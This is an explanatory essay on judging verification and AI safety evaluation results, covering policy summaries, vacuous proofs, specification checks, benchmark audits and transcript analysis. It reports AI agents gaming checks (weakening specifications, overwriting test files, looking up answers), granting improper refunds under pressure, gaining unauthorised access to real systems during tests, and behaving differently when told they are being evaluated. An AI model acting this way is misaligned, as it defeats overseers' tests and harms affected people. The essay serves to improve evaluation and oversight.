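A summary of what a specification allows can greatly improve people's answers to questions about it. *Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis* (Vatsa, Hall and Eiers, 2026) studied access policies, which determine who may use which files and services in a company's cloud account. A policy can contain many rules that allow or deny access, and its author may not realise what they permit together.

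Their tool, PolicySummarizer, works in four steps:

1. It translates the policy into logical constraints and builds an automaton that accepts exactly the requests the policy allows.
2. It extracts a pattern that describes the accessible files. This is precise but often unreadable. In one example, the pattern had more than 4,000 characters.
3. A language model simplifies the pattern. In the example, the result is that anyone can read files in one folder whose names end in "mp3" and files in another whose names end in "txt".
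4. The tool counts the strings, up to a fixed length, that match both patterns, and divides by the number that match at least one. If this similarity is below a threshold chosen by the user, the tool shows the long pattern instead.

The researchers tested the tool on 41 graduate students and software engineers. In one task, participants had to find out what a policy exposed. The policy contained several restrictive rules as decoys and one broad rule that opened everything. In the other task, they compared two versions of a policy and listed the paths that had become accessible and those that had become inaccessible. The versions looked different but allowed the same requests, so the right answer for both lists was "none".

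| Correct answers (out of 41) | Policy text only | With PolicySummarizer |
|---|---|---|
| List everything the policy exposes | 25 (61%) | 41 (100%) |
| Name an exposed path outside the "reports" storage | 29 (71%) | 35 (85%) |
| List the paths that the change opened | 18 (44%) | 39 (95%) |
| List the paths that the change closed | 16 (39%) | 38 (93%) |

All the improvements were statistically significant except the one on the second question, which was also the only question participants could not answer by copying the summary. With the tool, all 41 participants correctly listed what the policy exposed, but six of them couldn't name a suitable example, so copying a correct summary was easier than using it.

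All participants did the tasks first with the policy text and then again with the tool. Vatsa and colleagues chose this order because the tool would have given away the answers, but practice could therefore explain some of the improvement. To estimate how much, they assumed that the whole improvement on the second question came from practice. Twelve participants had got that question wrong at first, and the number of correct answers rose by six, a correction rate of one half. At that rate, the hardest question would have had 16 + ½ × 25 = 28.5 correct answers, well below the 38 they observed. The calculation assumes that practice helps equally with every question, but even a considerably higher rate would leave a gap.

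Thirty-six of the 41 participants preferred the tool to the policy text, and average confidence on the comparison task rose from 2.8 to 4.0 out of 5. Accuracy rose too, so the greater confidence was justified. In the Bosch experiment, by contrast, some engineers felt more confident without finding a correct fix.

### When the explanation is wrong

Neither of these tasks included a wrong summary, so the study can't show whether people would notice one. Some of PolicySummarizer's simplified patterns are wrong. For 546 policies from Amazon's cloud, the language model's best attempt out of five matched the exact pattern in 497 cases. With a similarity threshold of 0.8, the tool would show four inexact summaries and fall back on the long pattern 45 times. Even a summary that is 99% similar could omit the one path that exposes customer data. Vatsa and colleagues recommend a threshold of 1.0 for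 critical reviews, which removes all known errors up to the length limit but leaves the reader with the long pattern for 49 policies, or 9%.

Without such a check, a clear explanation is weak evidence that the explainer understood the policy. The researchers asked several language models to explain policies and then predict whether each policy would allow particular requests. The reasoning models' explanations stayed highly consistent when each model rebuilt the policy from its own explanation and described it again. But these models predicted only 59% to 68% of the outcomes correctly, when guessing would give 50%. Models such as Grok 3, which did best, are no longer current, but readers can't judge newer models by their fluency either.

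People may accept a wrong answer more readily when it comes with an explanation. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), Bansal and colleagues asked participants to judge the tone of reviews and answer questions from a law school admission test, with advice from an AI system that was about as accurate as they were. Participants who saw explanations were more likely to accept the advice, whether it was right or wrong, and made no better decisions than those who saw only the system's answer and its confidence. Researchers call the acceptance of wrong answers overreliance.

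Vasconcelos and colleagues argued in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023) that people weigh the effort of checking an AI's suggestion against the benefits. In five experiments with 731 participants, a simulated AI system suggested the way out of a maze. Explanations reduced overreliance when the maze was hard to solve alone and the explanation made the suggestion easy to check. Higher pay for correct answers also reduced overreliance. If they are right, many earlier explanations failed because checking them took nearly as much effort as doing the task without help.

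The two results are consistent, and both favour explanations that an engineer can check. For example, she can check "at step 4, the code ran without approval" by looking at one row of the trace. "The gate verifies approval before every deployment" is harder to check, because it only restates the verdict in friendlier words. A more useful explanation of a pass would list the assumptions behind it and include a run in which the gate refuses a request, since she can compare both with what she knows about the company. For an access policy, she can pick a file that the summary leaves out and test whether the policy denies access to it. Amazon already provides tools for testing single requests.

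Vatsa and colleagues' results support the hopeful side of this argument, since their summaries replaced a comparison that most participants got wrong. Such summaries might also lead people to accept mistakes. This remains to be tested, and a team that wants to introduce an explanation tool can test it on its own engineers.

### A test that a team can run

The team needs a set of verdicts for which it already knows the right decision, including some that an engineer should reject. Forty is a reasonable number, with 30 sound and 10 unsound. At two or three minutes each, they take an engineer between 80 minutes and two hours.

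**Seed realistic mistakes.** The unsound verdicts should come from errors that the team could plausibly make. For the approval gate, these might be:

- a pass for the faulty gate because the property lacks G
- a pass that assumes nobody ever withdraws an approval
- a pass for a gate that never runs any code
- a failure caused by an input that the real system can't produce

The tool should generate the explanations for these cases as it normally does. If someone writes deliberately poor ones instead, the test measures only whether engineers notice poor writing. If the tool uses a language model, the team should also include some sound verdicts with mistaken explanations and count them separately.

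To test whether an explanation helps, it is better to ask an engineer for a decision, such as "Would you release this gate on the basis of this result?", than to ask whether the explanation is clear. She should also explain her decision, because she may reject an unsound verdict for the wrong reason.

**Each engineer should judge some cases with explanations and some without.** The 40 cases should form two similar sets, each with 15 sound and 5 unsound verdicts. Half of the engineers see explanations for the first set only, and the other half see them for the second set only. Every case is then judged both with and without its explanation, but no engineer sees the same case twice, which avoids the practice problem in the studies of PolicySummarizer and the Bosch explanations. When engineers don't have the explanation, they should still have whatever they use today, such as the raw trace.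 The order of the two sets should vary between engineers so that tiredness doesn't affect one version more than the other.

**Count correct acceptances and correct rejections separately.** An overall score can hide overreliance, as these invented results show:

| | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Sound verdicts accepted | 80% | 97% |
| Unsound verdicts rejected | 60% | 30% |
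| Correct decisions overall | 75% | 80% |

The overall score improves because three-quarters of the verdicts are sound and engineers now accept nearly all of those. But they also accept 70% of the unsound ones, up from 40%.

**Test results need adjusting for real conditions.** If only 5% of the verdicts in daily work are unsound, the explanation would prevent about 160 needless investigations per 1,000 verdicts and let through 15 additional unsound verdicts. It would be worth having only if accepting an unsound verdict does less than about ten times as much harm as a needless investigation. For a gate that protects live servers, it probably does far more. The real result could also be worse than the test suggests, because engineers who know they are being tested may be more suspicious than usual.

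The team needs about 42 judgements of unsound verdicts with the explanation and 42 without it to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in correct rejections from 60% to 30%. Each engineer supplies five of each, so nine engineers would be just enough, but a dozen or more would be safer because some people respond to explanations more strongly than others. Detecting a smaller fall requires many more judgements, so a small test that finds no difference doesn't rule out overreliance.

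The team can also record how confident each engineer is in each decision. If engineers are as confident when they accept unsound verdicts as when they accept sound ones, the team can't use their confidence to decide which verdicts need a second reviewer. It would be better to choose those verdicts by how much damage a wrong decision could cause.

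## Judging code and mathematics that AI systems have verified

People used to write the specification even when a tool found the proof, but AI systems now often write the specification, the program and the proof together. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argues that language models are well suited to writing proofs, because a small proof checker rejects every invalid proof and makes the model try again.

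A proof checker can confirm that a proof establishes its specification, but not that the specification is right. A model that can't prove a hard statement can write an easier one and prove that instead, so an engineer has to read the statement more closely than the proof. The proof is often too long to read. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) reports that the company's model Claude wrote 13 million lines of Lean in 11 days to prove the theorem. Mathematicians can still judge what the result means, because the theorem takes one line to state. A program's specification can be much longer, and if a model wrote that too, perhaps nobody has read it.

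### Three questions about an accepted proof

Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026), in *Verified but Vacuous*, separate three questions that a single "verified" figure runs together:

1. Did the verifier accept the proof?
2. Does the proof refer to the specification?
3. Does the specification match the requirement?

An automatic check answers the second question for Dafny programs whose specification is in a separate file of named definitions. It requires at least one postcondition to mention one of those names. The check runs in less than a hundredth of a second per component, but it examines only names, so answering the third question takes tests or a careful reader.

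Their example is a routine that should return the largest number in a list. In Dafny, a faulty version might look like this:

```
predicate MaxCorrect(nums: seq<int>, r: int) { r >= 0 }

method Max(nums: seq<int>) returns (r: int)
  ensures MaxCorrect(nums, r)
{ r := 0; }
```

For the list [5, 3, 7], the routine returns 0 instead of 7. Dafny accepts it because MaxCorrect requires only that the answer not be negative. The postcondition also mentions MaxCorrect, so the routine passes the name check. Other postconditions give different combinations:

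| Postcondition | Dafny accepts a routine that always returns 0 | Passes the name check | Matches the requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Yes | No | No |
| r ≥ 0 | Yes | No | No |
| MaxCorrect(nums, r), defined as r ≥ 0 | Yes | Yes | No |
| r is in the list and no number in the list is larger | No | No | Yes |

Vempaty and colleagues stress that a missing reference does not prove that a postcondition is empty, because a programmer can write a good one without using a named definition. The last row illustrates this caveat. A failed name check is therefore only a reason to read the postcondition.

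#### What the acceptance rate concealed

Researchers used Claude Opus 4.7 to reproduce an existing method in which a language model writes Dafny code and a tool converts it to Python. On HumanEval, a collection of 164 short programming tasks, Dafny accepted 99.1% of 1,640 samples. Only 5.3% of the accepted samples had any postcondition, and only 1.9% had one that mentioned a named definition. On two other collections, the share with a postcondition that mentioned a named definition was 2.7% and 2.3%.

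The method's prompt probably explains much of this. Its example has no postcondition and puts the expected answers in "expect" statements, which Dafny assumes during verification and tests only when the program runs, so the figures don't show that Claude avoids specifications when someone asks for them. Most of the code was probably right, since 92.6% of the samples passed HumanEval's standard tests. But for most samples, Dafny had proved only basic facts, such as that the code terminates, and nothing about the answer.

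Vempaty and colleagues' pipeline rejects every component that fails the name check. They tried it on two collections of Rust programming tasks. In one collection, 124 of the 1,080 fully verified programs (11.5%) failed hidden tests, as did 229 of 1,545 (14.8%) in the other. These failures could come from weak specifications, errors in the translation from Dafny to Rust, or mistakes in the tests, and the researchers did not separate these causes.

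A more direct check is to run the postcondition on known answers. For the list [5, 3, 7], it should accept 7 and reject 0. The researchers applied this and other checks from the same benchmark to 1,316 samples that had passed both Dafny and the hidden tests, and only 535 (41%) passed every check. A program can therefore give the right answers even if its specification doesn't meet the benchmark's standard.

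### Replacing the goal

A strong conclusion is worthless if the assumptions can never all be true. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, give an example from a benchmark that contains deliberately wrong steps. A model had to translate into Lean the claim that if 3^x = 5, then 3^(x+2) = 51. The right answer is 45. The model wrote:

```
theorem step (x : ℕ) (h : 3^x = 5) : 3^(x+2) = 51
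```

The symbol ℕ makes x a natural number, and no natural number satisfies 3^x = 5. The impossible assumption makes the false equation provable.

Mei and Douglas (2026), in *Beyond LLM Judge*, describe a test for proofs that succeed only because their assumptions contradict each other. Once a proof is complete, their tool replaces the conclusion with VacQ, an arbitrary symbol with no known properties, and compiles the same proof again. A genuine proof should fail, because it was written for the old conclusion. A proof that derives a contradiction from the assumptions will still compile, because a contradiction proves anything, including VacQ. Dafny's contradiction warnings and classical vacuity checks rest on the same idea, that a proof should depend on its stated conclusion.

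#### The Fresnel zeros

The test came from a mistake in the researchers' project, a translation of the Digital Library of Mathematical Functions into Lean. One entry gives approximate positions for the zeros of the Fresnel integral C(z), a function of a complex number, in the region where the real and imaginary parts are both positive. The Lean version assumed that a sequence z₀, z₁, z₂, … contains every zero in this region and that its real parts keep increasing, whereas the library orders the zeros by absolute value.

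The two Lean assumptions contradict each other. The imaginary parts of the zeros in the sequence approach 0. Swapping the real and imaginary parts of a zero gives another zero in the same region, so there are zeros with real parts arbitrarily close to 0. One of them must have a smaller real part than z₀, which is supposed to have the smallest.

The proof compiled, and every language-model judge in the comparison accepted the statement as a correct translation. The goal-replacement test caught it.

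The test needs a finished proof, so it can't save anyone the effort of proving a worthless statement. It also misses contradictory assumptions if the proof doesn't use the contradiction. And if a proof begins by splitting or rewriting its conclusion, it will stop compiling after the replacement even if it later relies on a contradiction. An engineer can supplement the test by finding one set of values that satisfies all the assumptions.

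#### The cost of stricter checking

Mei and Douglas combine this test with language-model judges and a numerical check, which evaluates a formula at sample points. A statement passes only if no check flags it. On 471 statements from their project, 182 correct and 289 incorrect, the results were:

| | GPT-5.5 as the only judge | All checks together |
|---|---|---|
| Incorrect statements among those accepted | 28 of 178 (15.7%) | 5 of 105 (4.8%) |
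| Correct statements flagged | 32 of 182 (17.6%) | 82 of 182 (45.1%) |

The combination caught 23 more incorrect statements and raised 50 more false alarms, or about two for each additional error caught. That trade-off is reasonable for a mathematical library that other people will build on, especially since AI agents deal with many of the simpler alarms. A small team that has to read every alarm may not find it acceptable.

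The share of accepted statements that were incorrect also fell in two collections from other researchers, from 4.4% to 1.9% in one and from 14.8% to 9.2% in the other. Those collections had no finished proofs, so goal replacement did not contribute to these drops, and the Fresnel case remains the best evidence for it.

The numerical check was the most precise. It flagged 76 statements in one collection of graduate-level problems, and all of them had real defects. One was an error bound that was already false in the original text, with f(z) = e^z as a counterexample. The Lean version translated the bound faithfully, so a judge that only compared the two would find no mismatch. A specification can likewise be wrong because it exactly matches a requirement that is wrong.

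### Translating the specification back into English

When a model compares a specification with a requirement, the requirement may bias how it interprets the specification. After reading "sort a list", for example, it may accept "the output is in increasing order", even though a program that always returns an empty list satisfies that specification.

*claimcheck* (Amster, Baker and colleagues, 2026) prevents this by hiding the requirement from the model that translates the specification into plain English. A second model then compares the translation with the requirement. In one example, the requirement was to remove the front element of a list. The first model translated the specification as keeping "all elements except the last one", and the second flagged that the element was removed from the wrong end.

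The researchers tested the tool on 3,234 pairs of requirements and formal statements in four languages. All 182 defective Dafny examples pass verification, so the verifier can't catch their defects. About a third of the pairs contain harmless rewrites, such as a double negation, so that a judge can't do well just by noticing that a statement was edited. The score is the average of the percentage of faithful statements accepted and the percentage of defective statements rejected.

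| Method | Lean | Isabelle | Rocq | Dafny |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model sees both texts | 79.7 | 81.5 | 79.6 | 84.0 |
| The same, with a list of harmless rewrites and common errors | 83.2 | 85.3 | 83.0 | 88.9 |
| claimcheck | 87.9 | 91.3 | 88.0 | 93.1 |

Most of claimcheck's advantage over the second method came from accepting more faithful statements. On Lean, it missed 11.6% of defective statements, compared with 4.1% for the second method. Mei and Douglas made the opposite trade, catching more defective statements but accepting fewer faithful ones. A reviewer who mainly fears accepting a wrong statement needs the rate of missed defects reported separately, because it can't be seen in the average.

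The tool caught 6 to 9 percentage points fewer defects when the first model could see the requirement. But a stronger judge benefits less from the two-step method. Gemini 3.7 Flash scored between 91.4 and 94.8 when it saw both texts, and claimcheck stayed within a point of Gemini's score with the list alone. That comparison used a variant that also shows the judge the formal statement. This variant did worse than the standard tool with the main judge, so Gemini might have gained slightly more from the standard version.

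A product manager who can't read Dafny can also compare the English text with what she asked for. The same technique can check guardrail rules that a model has translated from a company policy. But Mei and Douglas's judges also used back-translation and still accepted the Fresnel statement. Even when the English version is accurate, readers will catch an impossible assumption only if they recognise that it is impossible.

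### How often generated specifications fall short

If a trusted specification already exists, a verifier can compare the generated one with it. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *VerusEval*, do this for Verus, the verifier for Rust. Let P and Q be the generated precondition and postcondition, and P₀ and Q₀ the trusted ones. The two specifications are equivalent if Verus can prove four implications:

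P₀ → P, P → P₀, Q₀ → Q and Q → Q₀.

A failed implication suggests where to look. If Q → Q₀ fails, the generated postcondition may allow wrong answers. For example, a routine may be meant to return a shortest list from a collection of lists, but the generated postcondition requires the right length without requiring that the list belong to the collection. For the collection containing [1, 2] and [3], it would allow [9].

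The researchers ran four AI workflows with five models on 762 tasks. Of the 7,081 accepted programs they could assess, only 42.3% passed all three checks: a search for trivial specifications, tests with known inputs and outputs, and the comparison with the trusted specification. The search found trivial specifications in 104 programs (1.5%). The comparison raised most of the flags. In 84% of the programs it flagged, Verus could not prove P → P₀ or Q₀ → Q, so the generated specification may allow inputs that the trusted one excludes or reject answers that the trusted one allows.

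Tests alone would have given a more favorable result. They rejected 23.6% of the accepted programs, but Verus could prove equivalence for only 63.2% of those that passed. To find out why tests miss differences, the researchers altered 943 specifications in known ways. The tests detected 82% of the changes, including 334 of 415 weakened postconditions, but none of the 72 postconditions that were stricter than the reference.

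The 42.3% figure is cautious, because a failed proof attempt doesn't establish a real difference. More than half of the flagged programs had no other evidence against them. About 24% of the accepted programs had a failed test case or a provably trivial specification, so the share of good specifications probably lies between 42% and 76%. Some of the models, such as GPT-4o, are much less capable than today's models.

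Verus accepted 24 percentage points more programs from DeepSeek-Reasoner than from Llama on the same tasks, but the two models' specifications showed no clear difference in correctness. The trusted specifications also contained mistakes. The researchers reviewed 61 suspicious ones and labelled 36 as probably defective. After they corrected one, 10 of the 11 generated specifications that had failed against it were equivalent to the corrected version.

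#### Real software

*SWE-Proof* (Ma, Mikek and colleagues, 2026) extends the question from short exercises to 500 reported problems in real software projects. About a quarter of Claude Opus 4.8's repairs that passed every hidden test still failed on some other input. The model resolved 95.1% of the problems when given a correct formal specification, up from 85.0% without one. When it had to write its own specification, it did no better than with none.

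Only 56% of those self-written specifications passed the researchers' audit. The most common fault was covering only part of the required behaviour. So a formal specification can help a capable model considerably, but the main difficulty is still writing the right one.

### Stating exactly what was proved

A correct specification doesn't help if the proof is about a different program. Tolmach and Klaus describe a test in which researchers asked Claude for a formal model of Etcd, a system that keeps data consistent across machines. Claude returned what was essentially the textbook algorithm, which passed every automatic check but had little to do with Etcd's code. Formal models written by leading AI systems scored near 100% for syntax but only about 46% for agreement with the real software.

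One way to avoid this gap is to verify the compiled program itself. In Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), the company and the startup Theorem report that Claude proved security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. "Claude proved 123 libraries secure" would be a misleading summary. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the guarantee has precise bounds, and each one leaves something open:

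| What the proofs cover | What they leave open |
|---|---|
| 239 entry points from existing fuzz tests, which feed generated inputs to a library | Other ways of calling the libraries |
| The program exits normally, with no crash, memory error or failed assertion | Wrong answers that no assertion checks |
| Every input under 64 MB | Larger inputs |
| Single-threaded programs compiled for RISC-V chips | Programs with several threads, and other chips |
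| A model of Linux with a fixed amount of memory | A real system that behaves differently |

The type of chip is an important limit on a verification verdict. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, notes that x86 chips are much more widely used than RISC-V chips but harder to model. Claude also patched some bugs, and a proof about patched code doesn't protect anyone still running the old version.

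Within these bounds, the proofs cover every input, which makes them far stronger than the fuzz tests they came from. Anthropic is also publishing specifications for targets that Claude could not prove, so reviewers can see some of the failures.

Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, observes that people mean many different things by "formally verified". An engineer can avoid the ambiguity by replacing the phrase with a sentence that includes the bounds. For the repaired approval gate, she might write:

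> The model of the gate runs code only at steps where ok is 1, for every sequence of requests and approvals, of any length. The proof assumes that ok reflects the reviewer's latest decision. It does not cover other routes to the servers or guarantee that approved code runs.

### A reviewer's checklist

A reviewer can work through the following steps without reading the proof:

1. **Read the statement and every definition it uses.** Try to think of a useless program that would satisfy it, such as one that returns 0, returns an empty list or blocks every deployment.
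2. **Look for shortcuts.** Search for axioms, "assume" statements and Lean's "sorry", which stands in for a missing proof. Wesselink, Huizing and van de Wetering (2026), in *LLM-Assisted Verification in Dafny*, describe tools that reject such shortcuts automatically. If an axiom describes existing code, test it against that code.
3. **Find the postcondition of each important routine.** If there is none, the proof established little about the answer.
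4. **Try right and wrong answers.** The specification should accept the former and reject the latter. If the program fixes a bug, run the verifier on the old version too. Ma and colleagues require the old code to fail, and they also make small deliberate changes to the new code and expect most of those to fail.
5. **Check that the assumptions are possible.** Find an example that satisfies all of them, then replace the goal and see whether the proof still compiles.
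6. **Have a model translate the specification into English without seeing the requirement.** For a high-stakes system, a person should make the comparison.
7. **Check that the proof is about the real program.** Proofs about compiled code are best. If the proof covers a separate model, run the model and the program on the same inputs. Ma and colleagues use at least 100,000 inputs for each function.
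8. **Lock the approved specification before the AI system starts on the proof.** Wesselink and colleagues lock every definition that it depends on as well, because weakening a definition would weaken the specification without changing its text.
9. **Write down what the proof covers.** Include the version of the code, the limits on its inputs, the platform and anything the proof assumes about the surroundings.

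## Checking the result of an AI safety evaluation

An AI safety evaluation usually produces only a count, whereas a proof comes with a statement an engineer can read line by line. The facts behind the count are scattered through the test set-up and the records of the runs.

The company in the earlier example dropped its approval gate and relies on a written instruction to the agent. A developer tests the agent in 200 staged scenarios, and a grader (either a program or a language model) checks each run for unapproved deployments. She receives the summary "no harmful actions in 200 scenarios". Before she relies on it, she needs to know whether the agent had a chance to deploy anything.

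### Scenarios that could not go wrong

If the agent misbehaves with probability p in each scenario, and the scenarios are independent, the chance of n clean runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If 200 runs produce no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 1.5%. If the true rate were higher, the chance of seeing at least one failure in those runs would have been more than 95%.

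Now suppose that the tool for connecting to the servers was broken in 150 scenarios, so the agent never got as far as a deployment. Those runs would have been clean whatever the agent was inclined to do. They are empty passes, the counterpart of a vacuous pass in model checking, and the developer should leave them out:

| Runs counted | Clean runs | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|---|
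| All scenarios | 200 | 1.5% |
| Scenarios with a working tool | 50 | 5.8% |

If the 50 scenarios are ten stories in five wordings each, and the agent reacts the same way to every wording of a story, she has only ten independent observations and the bound rises to 26%.

She could have found the broken tool with a **positive control**, a run in which the harmful action is certain to be attempted. For example, a short script could replace the agent in each scenario and deploy code without approval. The grader should then report 200 harmful actions. If it reports 50, something is wrong with the other 150 scenarios or with the grader.

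A positive control serves the same purpose as a witness, and it also tests the grader, a component with no equivalent in a model checker. But a script follows fixed steps, so it can't show that a scenario would ever lead a model to misbehave. To test that, the developer can run a second control with a model instructed to ignore approvals.

### What audits of benchmarks have found

Empty passes are common in published benchmarks, which are shared collections of test tasks. In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025), Zhu, Jin and colleagues present the Agentic Benchmark Checklist and apply it to ten popular benchmarks for AI agents. In seven, an agent could pass some tasks without the intended ability or fail them despite having it. Seven had weaknesses in how they graded the outcome, and eight had unacknowledged design flaws.

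The airline section of τ-bench tests customer-service agents. In 38% of its tasks, the customer asks for something the rules forbid, such as changing a non-refundable ticket. The agent should refuse, and the grader checks that the booking database is unchanged. An agent that returned only empty replies therefore passed 38% of the tasks, while an agent built on GPT-4o passed 35%.

The developer's evaluation has the same weakness in a more extreme form, because an agent that does nothing would get a perfect score. She should also report how often the agent completed approved deployments, just as the gate needed a second property to rule out blocking everything.

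Other faults in the audit raised or lowered scores by similar amounts:

| Benchmark | Fault | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-Lancer (software development) | Agents can overwrite the files that test their work | An agent can score 100% without solving a task |
| KernelBench (code for graphics chips) | The random tests vary the numbers but not the shape or memory layout of the data | Scores about 31 points too high |
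| OSWorld, Chrome tasks (operating a computer) | Websites changed after the benchmark's release, which broke 13 of 46 tasks | One agent's score 28 points too low |

Zhu and colleagues also used the checklist to repair CVE-Bench, which tests whether agents can exploit known flaws in web applications. One grader looked for a SLEEP command in the database log, but a command can appear in the log without taking effect. This error raised scores by 32.5%. In trial runs, agents passed one type of attack every time, which revealed another fault. They could reach the target server directly over the test network without attacking the application.

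Audits from 2026 found such faults in newer benchmarks too. For *Veritas* (2026), an AI agent read graders' code and wrote answers intended to expose mistakes. The researchers counted a fault only if the grader, when run on one of these answers, gave the wrong score that the agent had predicted. They found faults in 27 of 82 tasks in Agents' Last Exam.

In DeepSWE, another benchmark in the same audit, the graders for 36 of 106 tasks still gave full marks to the reference solution after the researchers removed one block of its changes. This check applies the mutation test from hardware verification to a grader. A third benchmark, MCP-Atlas, uses a language model as its judge. In 72 of 500 tasks, that judge gave different verdicts on identical input, and in 47 it rejected a correct answer because of a change in wording.

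A review before release can miss errors in a benchmark. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026) notes that even benchmarks that people have checked by hand can reject correct solutions. *Benchmarks as Software* (2026) proposes regular audits after release, in which an AI agent checks that each task is solvable and that its grader accepts valid solutions and rejects invalid ones.

Most of these benchmarks measure ability, so a broken task often lowers the score and gives the maker of a capable model a reason to complain. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) advises evaluators to treat a 0% pass rate over many trials as a sign of a broken task or grader before concluding that the model is incapable. A 0% harmful-action rate deserves the same suspicion but rarely gets it, because everyone hoped for that result.

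### Reading what the agent did

The transcript of an agent's run records the agent's instructions and messages, the tools it used and what they returned. It serves the same purpose as the trace in model checking. A transcript can be as long as a novel, so evaluators increasingly use software to search transcripts.

*Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), gives an early example. It covers 6,390 attempts at 71 cybersecurity challenges by agents based on nine models. Many failures had little to do with skill. One agent refused the task in 10% of its attempts, and another triggered its provider's filter for policy violations in 30%. Two agents used a tool in fewer than half of their turns, although their instructions required one in every turn.

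An agent that refuses the whole task or gives up early never takes a harmful action, so a safety evaluation would count many of these runs as good results. The developer has to separate them from runs in which the agent had the opportunity to take a harmful action and waited for approval.

#### How the tools search

Docent, from the research organisation Transluce, uses a language model to answer a question about each transcript separately, such as whether the agent tried to open files that don't exist. It then groups the answers into clusters. If the developer asked "What stopped the agent from deploying?", one cluster might contain 150 connection errors, and she would find the broken tool without reading 150 transcripts.

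AISI and the company Meridian Labs built a similar open-source tool, *Inspect Scout*. Users write "scanners" that search transcripts by matching fixed patterns or by using a language model, and users can compare the results with human labels.

A scanner that matches a fixed pattern can find an error message that never varies, but finding refusals takes a scanner that can interpret the text. *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) describes an evaluation in which models did unexpectedly badly at cybersecurity tasks. Some transcripts contained refusals, so the researchers searched for "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry". The search found a few cases but missed others, because models refuse in many different ways.

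The same guide recommends reading some transcripts in full before writing any scanner. Good candidates include runs that stopped near a limit and runs that succeeded in suspiciously few steps, which may indicate a shortcut.

#### What the searches found

In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) applied Docent to 13 models' runs on τ-bench's airline tasks. They began with tasks that almost every agent failed and tasks on which the more capable agents did relatively worse. Language-model judges then read each transcript and the reference answer, without seeing the score, and decided whether the agent should have passed. The researchers checked the results by hand.

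Of the 50 tasks, 25 had faults. Nine had a reference answer that contradicted the airline's policy, eight had ambiguous instructions, and eight had errors in the database or the grading. Removing these tasks raised the average share of tasks that a model solved in all five attempts from 20.8% to 40.0%, which implies an average of only 1.6% on the faulty tasks.

τ-bench therefore gave agents credit for doing nothing on some tasks and withheld credit for good work on others. An average score reveals neither error, and they can partly cancel out.

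The transcripts also showed that models with similar scores differed in safety. In 13 of the sound tasks, the simulated customer presses the agent to break the rules. GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 2.5 Flash had roughly equal overall scores, but GPT-4 Turbo was about four times as likely to give in and grant an improper refund, credit or upgrade.

A larger analysis, for the *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), used Docent with GPT-5 as the judge on 2,184 transcripts from 48 combinations of model and scaffold, the software that supplies a model's prompts and tools. According to Kirgis and colleagues, the leaderboard's researchers found web agents that looked up a benchmark's answers online and customer-service agents that refunded or charged more than double the correct amount.

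#### What a search can miss

In 2026, Anthropic discovered that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real companies' systems during cybersecurity tests. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected the models to the open internet. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) explains how the company searched for such cases.

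The first search covered about 141,000 transcripts from runs that might have had internet access and found three incidents. The AI agent that selected those transcripts had overlooked some, which contained a fourth incident. Anthropic then searched 481 million transcripts in two stages. The first stage flagged 9.2 million transcripts with signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and Claude reviewed these in the second. This search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity.

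The second search found all four known incidents, which served as positive controls. This is reassuring but limited evidence, because a search that misses half of all incidents would still find all four about one time in sixteen. The second search was also designed after Anthropic knew what those incidents looked like.

The choice of transcripts can also limit an audit. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) examines 150 runs that graders had marked as failures, to separate real mistakes by the agent from broken tasks and grading errors. Because the sample contains no passes, it can't show how often a grader accepts a bad run. The developer's grader flagged no runs, so she would have nothing to read if she read only flagged ones. She needs to read a random sample of the clean runs, and also look for failed attempts at unapproved deployment. A grader that checks only whether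 code reached the servers will miss an attempt that was stopped by an unrelated error.

### Rerunning with one change

Suppose the developer repairs the tool and repeats the 150 scenarios, and in one of them the agent deploys after the reviewer has withdrawn her approval. In the transcript, several pages of output from a test program follow the withdrawal. The developer suspects the agent lost track of her message.

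Any explanation the agent gave may not show why it acted, because a model's written reasoning can leave out the real cause. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening. A better test than the agent's explanation is to shorten the program's output, leave everything else the same and run the scenario again. This applies the counterfactual idea of a cause from trace analysis, except that the agent may behave differently on each run even if nothing changes.

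A single rerun proves very little. If the agent fails in 20% of runs of this scenario, one rerun will pass four times out of five even if the shorter output makes no difference. The developer should run the scenario many times with each output. If the agent failed in 10 of 50 runs with the long output and in 1 of 50 with the short one, a difference that large would occur by chance less than 1% of the time.

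She also has to choose the change before she looks for a difference. Transcript searches produce many correlations, and some will be accidental or have a common cause. For example, agents may check their work more often on easy tasks, which they would have passed anyway. For this reason, Kirgis and colleagues advise against making causal claims without an experiment.

In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), a researcher who writes as peralice on the forum LessWrong applied this method to a task with a tempting shortcut, adding one line to the prompt: "This environment is part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour."

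| Model | Took the shortcut, original prompt | Took the shortcut, with the added line |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |

The number of runs needed to detect a difference depends on its size. By a standard calculation, an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 34% to 7% requires about 34 runs of each version. The same chance of detecting a fall from 57% to 53% requires about 2,400 runs of each, so a small evaluation can't establish that a change has no effect.

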